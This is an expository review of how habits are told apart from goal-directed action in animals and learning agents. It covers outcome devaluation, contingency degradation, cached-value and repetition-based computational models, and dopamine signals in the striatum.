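# Habits in Goal-Directed Learners: Whether Fixed Stimulus-Response Behaviour Arises in Animals and Artificial Agents

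## What counts as a fixed response, and how it is told from goal-directed action

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes keep pressing after it no longer wants the food. Psychologists call this a habit and contrast it with goal-directed action, which an animal performs because it expects the action to bring something it currently wants. The contrast took its present form in laboratory work on rats in the 1980s and has since spread to research on addiction and obsessive-compulsive disorder. It also applies to machines, since a robot or game-playing program that learned from reward may keep giving a response that is no longer useful. The general term for both animals and machines is "fixed response", which means a learned action that a stimulus triggers whether or not the agent still wants the outcome. A habit is a fixed response in an animal or a person.

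Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, describe a clear case of a fixed response. They put 20 hungry rats in chambers with two levers. One signal, made of sound and light, meant that the left lever would deliver sucrose pellets, and a different signal meant that the right lever would deliver the same pellets. After six sessions, ten of the rats ate pellets on three separate days and each time got an injection of lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other ten got harmless salt water instead. The rats that had been made ill developed an aversion to the pellets. Back in the chamber, with neither lever now delivering pellets, they still pressed about as much as the healthy rats and mostly chose the lever that matched the signal. They pressed less than the healthy rats only when the levers delivered pellets again.

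Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call an action goal-directed only if the agent knows that it leads to the outcome and wants that outcome at the moment of choice. Each condition has its own test. A goal-directed action should stop if either the causal link or the desire is removed, while a fixed response continues. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the distinction in the older terms of learning theory. A goal-directed rat has linked the response to its outcome, while a habitual rat has linked the response to the surrounding stimuli and presses the lever without thinking of the food pellet.

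### Outcome devaluation

Outcome devaluation goes after the desire. It has three stages, and each closes off a particular misreading of the result.

Experimenters train the rat first, because it cannot act on knowledge it has had no chance to acquire. They usually reward only some lever presses. On a random-interval schedule, for instance, the first press after an unpredictable delay, averaging perhaps 30 seconds, produces a pellet. A rat used to irregular rewards keeps pressing for a while after they stop, so the experimenter has presses to measure later.

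The experimenter then devalues the outcome away from the lever, either by pairing it with illness or by feeding the rat until it is full. If the rat fell ill after pressing, it might later press less simply because pressing had been punished. In the standard design Bouton describes, control rats get the same pellets and the same lithium chloride but on different days, so the groups differ only in whether the food was paired with illness. Turner and Balleine gave their controls saline instead of lithium chloride, and they concede that this leaves the effects of nausea uncontrolled.

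Tests that use satiety need another safeguard, since a full animal may do less of everything. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, trained mice to press for a chocolate or a vanilla drink. Before one test, the mice had 45 minutes of free access to the flavour they had worked for, and before another they had the other flavour. The mice were full both times, so any difference in pressing had to come from which flavour they had just drunk. The team also checked that a separate group of eight mice could tell the two flavours apart.

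The last stage is a test that has to be run without reward. If pellets still came, the rat would press, get a pellet that now disgusts it, and learn not to press, so even a fixed response would fade. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, note that long-trained actions adjust quickly once the devalued outcome follows them. With no pellets in the test, the food's new value can affect pressing only through the rat's memory that pressing produces that food. This kind of memory can also increase pressing when an outcome becomes more valuable. Dolan and Dayan describe thirsty rats that learned to press for either water or a sodium solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had worked for sodium pressed more, though the lever now delivered nothing.

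Researchers have adapted the procedure for people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, list the main variants: feeding someone a snack until they are full, disconnecting the electrode that delivered a shock they had learned to avoid, or telling them that an outcome no longer counts. Devaluation is harder to guarantee in people, because someone who has eaten enough crisps may deliberately keep earning them to eat later. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, therefore argue that experimenters must check the loss of value in each participant, because a minority can produce a fall in the group's average rating.

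If all of this goes well and devaluation makes no difference, the experimenter has found an absence of goal-directed control, which is weaker than finding a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the animal may be confused, forgetful, or unable to connect what it knows about the lever with how it feels about the food. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues, in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not*, add two statistical problems. Animal experiments are often small, so they may miss a real effect. And because all unrewarded pressing declines, averaging over a long test can hide a difference that was clear in the first minutes.

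Turner and Balleine used two levers to meet this objection. A confused rat would have no reason to keep matching lever to signal, but their rats did. In a second experiment, with 23 rats, they made one signal unreliable, so that its lever produced pellets on only half of the occasions when the signal appeared. Devaluing the pellets then reduced pressing under the unreliable signal but not under the reliable one. The same rats could evidently act on their dislike of the pellets, but did not do so under the reliable signal. This is about as strong as behavioural evidence for stimulus control gets, though Turner and Balleine acknowledge that the rats may have been working for some feature of the pellet, such as its power to relieve hunger, that the taste aversion did not affect.

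### Contingency degradation

The second test leaves the outcome as attractive as ever and breaks its causal link to the action. Researchers measure that link as a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

*A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives a typical schedule for rats. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods. The first press in a period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet, so P(outcome | action) was 0.05. They then began dropping free pellets into periods without a press, also with probability 0.05. This reduced ΔP from 0.05 to zero, and the rat could now do equally well without pressing. Presses still produced pellets as often as before, so if reward simply strengthens whatever behaviour precedes it, it would have continued to strengthen pressing.

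Free food can reduce lever pressing for uninteresting reasons, such as the rat being busy eating. The experimenters therefore used two levers, one that earned grain pellets and one that earned chocolate, and gave away only one of the two foods. They gave it in sessions with either lever, but it weakened the link between pressing and reward only for the lever that earned the same food. A rat that tracks what its presses cause should give up that lever in particular.

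A little arithmetic ties the two tests together. Let u be the current worth of the outcome to the agent and c the effort of acting. The expected gain from acting, compared with doing nothing, is

ΔP × u − c

Devaluation reduces u to zero or below, and sufficient contingency degradation does the same to ΔP. Either change removes the gain from responding, so a goal-directed agent should stop. A smaller reduction in ΔP can leave responding worthwhile. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) trained people on a task in which a key press earned coins with probability 0.6 and waiting earned nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. Raising the chance of free coins to 0.3 would have halved ΔP, but pressing would still have been sensible. They raised it to 0.9, which made ΔP −0.3. Over a block of 120 one-second windows, constant pressing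 then earns about 72 rewards, while never pressing earns about 108. Continuing to press therefore costs money and is much harder to explain as a sensible choice.

Manusky and colleagues used a harsher version of this procedure, called the omission test. The drink arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and any press restarted the 20-second wait. Because mice still receive rewards during the test, one that keeps pressing may be slow to learn the new rule rather than acting from habit. The devaluation test largely avoids this ambiguity because it gives the animal nothing new to learn about the outcome.

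The two tests do not always agree. Molinero and colleagues cite work in which damage to hippocampal structures left rats insensitive to contingency degradation, but devaluation still affected them normally. They also describe *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, which reports that patients responded more than healthy volunteers when the link between action and outcome was weak, even though they could report correctly how much their actions mattered, so failing the degradation test does not necessarily show that a person is unaware of the contingency.

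### Reflexes, Pavlovian responses and skills

Several other kinds of behaviour look automatic but are not fixed responses in this sense. An innate reflex, such as blinking at a puff of air, is not learned. A Pavlovian response is learned, but the animal learns that a stimulus predicts a reward regardless of what the animal does. For example, a rat hurries to the food tray when a tone sounds because it has learned that the tone predicts food.

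Yin (2008), in *From Actions to Habits*, distinguishes Pavlovian from goal-directed behaviour by the link each depends on. Breaking the connection between tone and food changes Pavlovian approach, and breaking the connection between press and food changes a goal-directed press. Devaluation alone is a less dependable guide. Yin reports that Pavlovian approach weakens when the reward loses value, but *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* reports that this depends on what the rat approaches. Rats that went to the place where sucrose arrived were sensitive to its devaluation, but approach to the cue that predicted it persisted. A lever can also become a cue for food, so some pressing that looks habitual might be Pavlovian.

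Habits are most often confused with practised skills. A fast, effortless action can still serve a goal, but Watson and colleagues observe that some fields identify habits by speed or by people's own reports of acting without thinking. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, trained rats on a sequence of actions for either 20 or 60 days. By an overall measure, devaluation affected the sequence equally in both groups, so the practised rats' actions still depended on the value of the reward.

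### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the mathematical study of how any system, animal or artificial, can learn to choose actions that bring reward. In Dolan and Dayan's description, an agent is in a situation, called a "state", where certain actions are available. Each action leads, perhaps only with some probability, to a new state. States carry rewards or punishments whose size can depend on the agent's needs; water, for example, is worth more to a thirsty animal. The agent follows a policy, which maps each state to an action or to probabilities of actions. Learning means finding a policy that does well over the long run, so a good choice may give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

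An agent can choose actions in two broad ways. A model-based agent has learned what leads to what. It plans by working forward through a branching tree of possible actions and consequences, rating the end points by their current value to it, and picking the best branch. The computation required grows quickly with the depth of the tree. A model-free agent chooses from stored results of past experience without searching a tree. For instance, it may store a single number for how much reward pressing a lever has brought.

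Before devaluation, both agents press the lever. Afterwards, the model-based agent computes that pressing leads to a pellet that is now unpleasant, so it stops. The model-free agent still holds its old value for the lever press, so it continues until a bad pellet lowers that value. For this reason, many researchers identify model-based choice with goal-directed action and model-free choice with habit. Watson and colleagues report a standing objection that model-free choice is not habit, because a model-free agent still compares values, whereas a habit in the strict sense involves no evaluation.

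### Persistence, mechanism and necessity

Arguments about habits often conflate three questions that need different evidence. The first is whether the behaviour persists after the goal has changed. The second is whether, if so, a mechanism separate from whatever produces goal-directed action makes it persist. The third is whether any capable agent must have such a mechanism.

A well-run devaluation test shows whether one agent, after one course of training, keeps responding once the outcome has lost its value. It provides much less evidence about mechanism, because a stored value, a bare link from stimulus to response and a faulty planner can all leave the rate of pressing unchanged. Interventions in the brain can help distinguish these mechanisms, but only partly. When Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, in mice whose pressing had become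 insensitive to devaluation, the sensitivity came back. Silencing the region appears to have switched off a habit system and left the goal-directed one intact. Balleine and Dezfouli, discussing earlier results of the same kind, offer another interpretation, that habits are carried out faster than deliberate choices, so removing them may just give deliberation time to finish.

It is harder still to show that fixed responses are necessary. The usual argument is that planning is demanding and, as Bouton says, automatic routines leave working memory free for other things. How far this applies to an agent with different computational resources is an open question, which experiments on rats cannot settle. The fact that every reinforcement learner has a policy doesn't settle it either, because a policy records which action goes with which situation, and an agent may arrive at that action by lookup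 or by planning afresh each time.

Researchers disagree about all three. Some hold that habits come from a separate system that stores cached values, which are estimates of past reward that do not record which outcome produced it. Others think repetition itself strengthens habits, whether or not reward follows. Still others see fixed responses as compressed behaviour that saves an agent from attending to every detail of its situation. Sceptics suspect that many apparent habits are goal-directed actions whose goal the experimenter has misjudged. Researchers also disagree about whether training artificial agents by reward builds a collection of triggered responses or a planner that may have come to pursue the reward itself.

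## The view that a separate system stores the value of past actions

The oldest explanation of fixed responses is that reward strengthens the connection between a situation and an action. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, called this the law of effect. When an animal makes several responses in the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and those followed by discomfort become less so. Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour, as a state that the animal does nothing to avoid and often tries to keep. He expected a cat to learn quickly if turning a button opened its box after one second, but almost certainly never to learn if the delay was 500 seconds. The cat learns a link between the box and the button, which the food outside strengthens without becoming part of it.

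Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, later put the idea into equations. Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, proposed that a stimulus-response link grows whenever the response coincides with a reduction in some need, such as hunger. After N evenly spaced rewards its strength is

H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

where a sets the speed of learning. Hull multiplied H by the animal's current drive, among other things, to get its readiness to respond, so a full rat should press less than a hungry one. But hunger multiplies every food-related link alike. Hull's equations give no obvious reason why a rat full of chocolate should press less for chocolate than for vanilla.

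Edward Tolman held the rival view that animals learn which action brings which outcome. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that, under Tolman's theory, an animal should press a lever less when the food loses its value or pressing stops producing it, whereas under Thorndike's it should keep pressing. Devaluation experiments in the 1980s found both patterns, and in 1985 Anthony Dickinson proposed that both kinds of learning occur in the same animal. Balleine and Dezfouli describe a version in which lever pressing begins under goal-directed control while a stimulus-response link grows alongside it and eventually has the greater influence.

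Dickinson also offered an explanation for why the goal stops controlling behaviour, described in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011). Suppose every tenth press earns a pellet. While the rat is learning, its pressing rate varies, and pellets come faster when it presses faster, so it experiences a correlation between the two rates. After long training, both rates are high and steady. Pellets still depend on presses, but because neither rate varies, the rat no longer experiences the correlation, and the habit takes over.

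### Cached values

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, recast this account in terms of reinforcement learning. They proposed that the brain has two controllers, each able to work out the value of an action. They placed one, a model-based tree search, mainly in the prefrontal cortex. They placed the other, a model-free store of cached values, in the dorsolateral striatum, the region whose silencing restored sensitivity to devaluation in Manusky and colleagues' mice.

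In the simplest case, where one action leads straight to reward, the model-free controller learns by the rule

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the cached value of the action, r is the latest reward, and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward the agent received and the reward it expected. Each experience moves Q toward r by a fraction α of that difference.

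If α = 0.1, Q starts at zero, and every press earns a pellet worth 1, the first press raises Q to 0.1 and the second to 0.19. After N rewarded presses Q equals 1 − 0.9^N, which is 0.65 after ten presses and 0.88 after twenty. Hull's curve has the same form, with 10^(−a) in place of 0.9. The main difference is that the same rule also lowers a cached value when reward fails to come, whereas Hull needed a separate process of inhibition.

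If the pellets are then made worthless away from the lever, a model-based agent immediately values the press at 0, but the cached value stays at 0.88. In a test without pellets, each press multiplies this cached value, Q, by 0.9, so it takes seven presses to fall below half its starting value and is still 0.11 after twenty.

A healthy rat's cached value falls along the same curve, since its presses go unrewarded too. The theory therefore predicts that both groups will slow down together, which is how a habit looks in a devaluation test. If each returning pellet is now as bad as it used to be good, r is −1, and the theory predicts that six of them will bring Q from 0.88 to about zero. Turner and Balleine's rats fit these predictions, since they pressed less than healthy rats only once the levers delivered pellets again.

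A real lever press is a step removed from food, because the rat still has to go to the food tray, or magazine. The model-free controller handles such sequences by letting the cached value of the next step stand in for reward:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α[Q(enter magazine) − Q(press)]

(Full versions of the rule also add any immediate reward and discount later ones.) On the first trial, entering the magazine is still worth 0 when the rat presses, so the value of pressing doesn't change. On the second trial it rises by 0.01. After twenty trials, the value of magazine entry has reached 0.88, but that of pressing only 0.61. Value passes back only one step at a time, so caching uses experience inefficiently. A tree-searching agent that discovers food in the magazine can immediately use the discovery to value everything that leads there.

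The theory is appealing partly because something like the prediction error appears in the brain. Daw and colleagues point to midbrain dopamine neurons that project to the striatum. With learning, these neurons' bursts of firing shift from the reward to the stimulus that predicts it. They also cite experiments in which damage to the dorsolateral striatum kept long-trained pressing sensitive to devaluation, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even briefly trained pressing insensitive. Apparently either controller can guide behaviour when the other is disabled, which would be hard to explain if a single system did both jobs.

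### Choosing between the controllers

The worked example shows how a habit persists but not how it develops. After one rewarded press the cached value is 0.1, and devaluation does not change it. A purely model-free agent is therefore insensitive to devaluation from its first reward onwards, although its tendency to press is weaker at first. Moderately trained rats, however, press less when the food loses its value. If cached values explain later insensitivity, something else must control behaviour earlier, and the theory needs a rule for when control passes to the cached values.

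Daw and colleagues proposed that the agent relies on whichever controller is less uncertain. Each controller keeps a distribution of possible values for each action, and the agent uses the mean of the distribution with the smaller variance. If tree search estimates the value of pressing a lever at 0.6 with a variance of 0.01, and the cache estimates it at 0.9 with a variance of 0.03, the agent uses 0.6. It is then more likely to choose actions with higher values. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the true odds. An agent that has established that a lever delivers a reward on exactly half of presses is not uncertain in this sense, even though it can't predict the outcome of the next press.

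Both controllers start out uncertain, and tree search becomes more certain first because it makes better use of each experience. With training, the cache catches up. But searching a large tree takes time and memory, so a real brain has to approximate, and Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that accumulates with every step of the search. This noise remains however long training continues, whereas looking up a stored value adds none. So for a lever press, which is two steps from food, the cache eventually becomes more reliable, and the action stops responding to devaluation.

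The same reasoning yields two exceptions. The first is entering the magazine, which is only one step from food, so tree search accumulates less noise and stays in control however long training lasts. The second arises when a rat can earn two foods with two different actions and so divides its experience between them. Because the model assumes that the world may change, old experience gradually loses relevance, and the cache never collects enough recent data on either action to take control. Both exceptions appeared in the simulations and have counterparts in rats, though Daw and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence on magazine entry is weaker. In the data they reproduce, the effect reached significance only when the experimenters pooled the healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions.

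One attraction of this rule is that it does not treat habits as irrational. Both controllers estimate future reward, and the agent relies on the one that is likely to be more accurate. The agent goes wrong in a devaluation test because the cached value cannot reflect the devaluation. Illness lowers the value that tree search assigns to the press, but an agent that has come to trust the cache does not use that value.

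### The cost of deliberating

Keramati and colleagues object that in this model both controllers compute their answers on every trial, so a practised agent should decide no faster than a novice, whereas rats and people do get faster with practice. A rat learning a T-shaped maze pauses at the junction and looks from one arm to the other, but does so less as training continues. People learning which of two symbols calls for a response take longer to start moving while they are working out the rule than when they are applying it, though the movement itself takes just as long. Keramati and colleagues also consider the noise in the tree search ad hoc, since one fixed quantity has to represent limits of time, memory and energy.

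Their alternative is to make the agent decide whether thinking is worth the time. The cache answers first, with a spread of possible values for each action. Exact knowledge of an action's value would help only if it changed the choice, either because the apparent best action turned out worse than the runner-up or because some other action turned out better than the apparent best. The average improvement that the agent can expect from such knowledge is the value of perfect information. Against it stands the reward that the agent forgoes while it thinks. The agent deliberates about an action only if

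value of perfect information > τ × R̄

where τ is the time that deliberation takes and R̄ is the average reward the agent has recently been earning per unit of time.

Suppose the cached value of grooming is 0.5, and the cached value of pressing is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.9. Pressing averages 0.6, so the agent presses if it doesn't think further. If it knew that pressing was worth 0.3, it would groom instead and gain 0.2. If it knew the value was 0.9, it would still press and gain nothing. The value of perfect information is the average of these gains, 0.1. If thinking takes half a second and reward has been arriving at 0.1 per second, the agent forgoes 0.05 by thinking. This is less than 0.1, so it should think. After more training, the cache may have narrowed the value of pressing to 0.55 or 0.65. Both are higher than the value of grooming, so knowing which is correct is worth nothing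 and the agent presses straight away.

In the simulations, agents given 40 training trials before devaluation immediately stopped favouring the lever, while those given 240 continued to favour it at first. The long-trained agents had stopped deliberating after roughly 100 trials. As the unrewarded test continued, their average reward fell, so they lost less reward by taking time to deliberate. The cached values of their two options also moved closer together, which made deliberation more useful. Eventually they began to deliberate again and stopped favouring the lever. If rats work in the same way, a long test could mix habitual and goal-directed pressing, and a long-trained rat should hesitate more some way into the test than at its start.

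One weakness of the rule is that it assumes deliberation always yields the right answer. At the start of a new task, neither controller has learned anything, yet the agent still spends time planning. Keramati and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that planning uses early experience so efficiently that the agent does not waste time for long.

Dickinson's account and the two computational rules agree about the commonest experiments but come apart when two actions are available side by side. Keramati and colleagues drew up the predictions for behaviour after extensive training:

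| Actions available | Dickinson | Daw and colleagues | Keramati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Habit | Habit | Habit |
| Two, with the same outcome | Habit | Either | Goal-directed |
| Two, with different outcomes of equal value | Goal-directed | Goal-directed | Goal-directed |
| Two, with outcomes of clearly unequal value | Habit | Goal-directed | Habit |

When they wrote, experimenters had tested only the first and third rows, where all three accounts make the same prediction. Turner and Balleine's later experiment is close to the second row, since both levers delivered the same pellets. However, a signal indicated which lever would deliver them, so one lever was worth more than the other at any given moment. The results are broadly consistent with Keramati and colleagues' rule, since devaluation reduced pressing only when the signal was unreliable, leaving the better lever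 in doubt.

### Whether a habit can depend on reward

Many psychologists think the computational account has mislabelled its parts. Watson and colleagues report the objection that a habit in the traditional sense involves no weighing of values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues share this objection in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*. They would therefore count both model-free and model-based choice as goal-directed and explain habits by repetition alone.

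The history only partly supports this argument. Thorndike and Hull both held that reward strengthens the stimulus-response link, so the idea that habits depend on reward is not new. Thorndike also proposed a second law, under which repetition strengthens the link too. The model-free theory differs from the classic one in what the animal stores. Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021), in *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, observe that in the classic theory a cue calls up a response, whereas in the model-free theory it calls up a record of past reward, which the agent then uses to choose. A devaluation test cannot distinguish the two, because neither the response nor the record specifies the particular food.

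Contingency degradation is a stronger test. When free pellets arrive whether or not the rat presses, they also reward grooming and rearing. The cached values of those actions should rise towards that of pressing, and pressing should decline. In an omission test, where pressing cancels a pellet, every press produces a negative prediction error, and with α = 0.1 twenty presses should lower the cached value from 0.88 to 0.11. Yet well-established habits can survive both procedures. Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2017) want to keep the model-free account, but they concede in *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world* that its basic form predicts both results incorrectly.

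A direct test in people also counted against this view. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play a game in which each choice usually led to one picture and occasionally to another, and each picture sometimes paid a gold or silver coin. When a choice leads to its less common picture and that picture pays a coin, a model-free player repeats the choice. A model-based player tends to switch, because the other choice is more likely to lead back to that picture. After 200 trials, the experimenters told players that the container for one kind of coin was full, so more coins of that kind would be worthless, though every choice still cost a cent. People who had learned in a more model-based way were better at holding back from choices that led to the worthless coins (p = 0.003). How strongly they had learned in a model-free way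 made no detectable difference (p = 0.945).

If cached values drive habits, stronger model-free learners should persist more after devaluation. The result from Gillan and colleagues does not support this prediction, though it does support identifying goal-directed action with model-based choice. However, 200 trials is not long training, and Gillan and colleagues note that devaluation cannot distinguish a strong habit from weak goal-directed control.

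Pauli and colleagues offer two fixes. The first is to lower the learning rate as the agent gains experience of a stable task. If α has dropped to 0.01 by the time the cached value is 0.88, twenty unrewarded presses reduce that value only to 0.72, and the agent keeps pressing during the omission test. But a low learning rate should also make a habit fade slowly when a devalued food follows the action, and Balleine and Dezfouli report that long-trained actions adjust quickly in that case. The fix would then work only if the goal-directed controller took over at the right moment.

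The second repair adds Hebbian learning, in which connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are active together. Performing an action in a situation would then strengthen the link between the situation and the action even when no prediction error remains. This accounts for habits that persist after reward stops depending on the action, but it adopts the mechanism that the critics proposed. The cached value then explains only why rewarded actions are initially repeated, not why the habits persist.

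Defenders can point to evidence that this system plays a somewhat larger role. Melnikoff and colleagues describe work by Hackel and colleagues in which people returned to partners who had rewarded them often, independently of what they currently knew about a partner's worth. In another study in their collection, Morris and Cushman found signs of both model-free learning and planned sequences of actions in the same task, and concluded that "habit" probably covers several ways of choosing.

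## The view that repetition, not reward, fixes responses

Under Thorndike's second law, performing an action in a situation strengthens the link between the two, whether or not anything good follows. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, in *Habits without Values*, built a computational model of habits on this idea. One controller in the model is goal-directed and tracks what each action earns. The other has no information about reward. It keeps a habit strength, H, for every action available in a situation and updates it after each choice by the rule

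H ← H + α(a − H)

Here a is 1 for the action the animal has just taken and 0 for every other action, and α is again the learning rate. The difference a − H is the action prediction error. It is large when the animal does something unusual for that situation and close to zero when it does what it always does.

With α = 0.05 and H starting at zero, the first lever press raises the strength of pressing to 0.05 and the second to just under 0.10. After N presses in a row, the strength is 1 − 0.95^N, or 0.64 after 20 presses and 0.99 after 100. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which adopts the rule, notes that people's own ratings of how habitual a new behaviour has become follow a similar curve, rising fast at first and then levelling off.

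Cached values grow along a curve of the same shape, but the two theories make different predictions once reward stops. Unrewarded presses lower a cached value but raise habit strength, because each press is another repetition. Habit strength falls only when the animal does something else. A rat guided only by habit strength would have no reason to stop pressing. Real rats do slow down when the pellets stop, so on this view the goal-directed controller must slow them.

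### How goal-directed choice supplies the repetitions

Repetition alone can't lead an animal to food, because it only preserves what the animal was already doing. Miller and colleagues explain that the habit controller learns from every past action, including those the goal-directed controller chose. A hungry rat that has discovered what the lever does will press it repeatedly to get food, and each press strengthens the habit. Control of the behaviour then passes to the habit controller, even though that controller doesn't track reward.

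The model then has to divide control between the two. Leaving out two scaling constants, it gives each action a drive of

w × H + (1 − w) × Q

where Q is the value that the goal-directed controller assigns to the action and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on habit. The animal is more likely to take the action with the greater drive. Suppose that devaluation has reduced the value of pressing to 0, that grooming is worth 0.3, and that the habit strengths are 0.99 for pressing and 0.01 for grooming. If w is 0.2, pressing has a drive of about 0.20 and grooming about 0.24, so the rat mostly grooms. If w is 0.5, the figures are about 0.50 and 0.16, and it mostly presses a lever for food it doesn't want.

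Collingwood (2025), in *A Computational Model of Habits in the Brain*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, sets out how the model arrives at w. The weight on habit rises when one action has a much greater habit strength than the rest. It falls when reward depends heavily on what the animal does, which the model measures by the spread of the action values, counting each action in proportion to how often the animal takes it. For two actions whose values differ by d, with the animal choosing one of them with probability p, this measure is

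g = d × √(p(1 − p))

If d is 1, g is 0.5 when the rat presses half the time but only 0.10 when it presses 99 times in 100, although the lever works the same way in both cases. This is close to Dickinson's explanation, in which habits take over once behaviour hardly varies.

The same quantity explains the contingency degradation results that the simplest cached-value theory gets wrong. Free pellets make grooming as rewarding as pressing, so d and g fall to zero. The goal-directed controller then assigns both actions equal value, the weight on habit increases, and the rat keeps pressing. The quantity also explains why rats form habits sooner on interval schedules than on ratio schedules, where food depends on the number of presses. On an interval schedule, pressing twice as fast brings hardly any more food, so g is small from early in training.

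Miller and colleagues' simulations reproduced these effects along with insensitivity to devaluation, the strengthening of habits with overtraining, and the tendency of people and animals to repeat choices regardless of feedback. In one simulation, action A produced a reward half the time and action B never did, and after 1,000 trials the two swapped. The goal-directed controller soon assigned B the higher value, but the habit controller kept favouring A until long after the swap, when the simulated animal had been choosing B consistently. Experimenters had already reported the main effects before the model existed, so the simulations show only that repetition could produce them and leave open whether it does so in a brain.

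### Habit as a prediction of one's own action

Bogacz (2020), in *Dopamine role in learning and action inference*, tied a very similar learning rule to particular dopamine neurons. In this model, the goal-directed system learns how much reward an action brings in a given situation, and the habit system learns to predict which action the animal will take there. When the goal-directed system chooses an action that the habit system did not predict, one group of dopamine neurons signals the difference, and connections in the striatum change so that the habit system predicts that action next time. With practice, the habit system learns to mimic the goal-directed system. Other dopamine neurons signal errors in predicting reward.

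Miller and colleagues' model needs an arbiter to set the weight w, whereas Bogacz combines the two systems by Bayes' rule:

P(action | reward wanted, situation) ∝ P(reward wanted | action, situation) × P(action | situation)

The goal-directed system provides the first term on the right and the habit system provides the second. Habit therefore works as a prior, a default that the animal adjusts according to what it wants. If both systems' estimates follow bell curves and each press brings one unit of food, the best pressing rate is the average of the two estimates, weighted by their certainty.

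When a rat has eaten its fill, the goal-directed system's output might be zero presses a minute and the habit system's two. Early in training the habit system is very uncertain, and if its variance is nine times that of the goal-directed system, the rat presses 0.2 times a minute. The rat presses once a minute when the variances are equal, and 1.6 times a minute when the habit system's variance has shrunk to a quarter of the other's. Insensitivity to devaluation thus grows gradually. The prior can also be useful, because it gives the animal something sensible to do when it is unsure what its actions are currently worth.

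### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

Both models require a signal in the brain that responds to unexpected actions, whatever reward follows, and that fades with practice. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for it in the tail (the rearmost part) of the striatum, which gets its dopamine from neurons that respond mainly to movement. Thirsty mice poked their noses into a central port and heard a burst of overlapping tones. They could get water at one side port when most tones were low (5–10 kHz) and at the other side port when most were high (20–40 kHz).

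The mice needed the tail of the striatum both to learn the task well and to perform it. Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the tail in 11 mice before training, and these mice learned more slowly than 10 controls and reached a lower peak accuracy. Killing only the dopamine neurons that project to the tail had similar effects in 9 mice, compared with 5 controls, though these mice still moved between the ports at normal speed. In mice that already knew the task, temporarily silencing the tail with a drug impaired choices in 5 mice, while silencing the dorsomedial striatum, a region important for goal-directed learning, did not impair them in 3 mice.

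The team then measured dopamine with a fluorescent sensor, in the tail in 10 mice and in the ventral striatum, where reward prediction errors are well established, in 7. Dopamine in the tail rose when the mouse turned towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, even in an open arena with no task to do. The two regions behaved in nearly opposite ways:

| Change | Tail of the striatum: response to movement | Ventral striatum: response to the sound or reward |
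|---|---|---|
| Training continues | Shrinks | Grows, after an initial fall |
| Mouse repeats its last choice for the same sound | Smaller | Larger |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Larger | Smaller |
| Reward is bigger or smaller than expected | No significant change | Changes with the reward |

The learning rule predicts the decline with training, since a − H shrinks as H approaches 1. Mice also move differently as they become skilled, but the decline remained after Greenstreet and colleagues controlled for speed and turning angle. The white-noise test is stronger evidence that the signal does not reflect movement alone, because it grew in the six mice tested even though the movement was familiar and only its pairing with the sound was new.

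Stimulation experiments provided the evidence that this dopamine drives learning. The experimenters used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum on one side of the brain while the mouse was at the central port, on trials when the sound favoured the side port on the opposite side. Over a session the mice became biased towards that port, at both a lower light power (10 mice) and a higher one (7 mice). The bias built up gradually and was absent on the stimulated trials, so the dopamine was altering later choices and not directly causing movement towards the port. Stimulating the ventral striatum while the mouse was at the central port had no significant effect (8 mice at the lower power and 5 at the higher), and neither did stimulating the tail when the outcome arrived. The mice did not seek out or avoid places where the tail was stimulated, which makes it unlikely that they experienced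 the stimulation as a reward. The natural signal appears to work in the same direction, since in four mice a larger response on one trial went with a greater chance of repeating the choice on the next.

Repetition alone does not let an animal learn from reward. When Greenstreet and colleagues simulated a controller that had only action prediction errors, it kept choosing left and right at random because it had only random choices to copy. A controller with reward prediction errors learned the task unaided. The two together learned faster, but only after the reward-driven controller had made the choices consistent enough to be worth repeating. Control then moved to the repetition-based controller without an arbiter, provided that the reward-driven links between sounds and actions faded once rewards were no longer surprising.

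The mice showed a matching delay. Silencing either of the two main types of neuron in the tail had no significant effect on choices early in training, and affected them consistently only once accuracy had passed about 65%. Greenstreet and colleagues suggest that such a system is useful because it preserves choices that have been rewarded over a long period, even when rewards fluctuate. They cite work on the corresponding region in primates, where learned links lasted more than 100 days without reinforcement.

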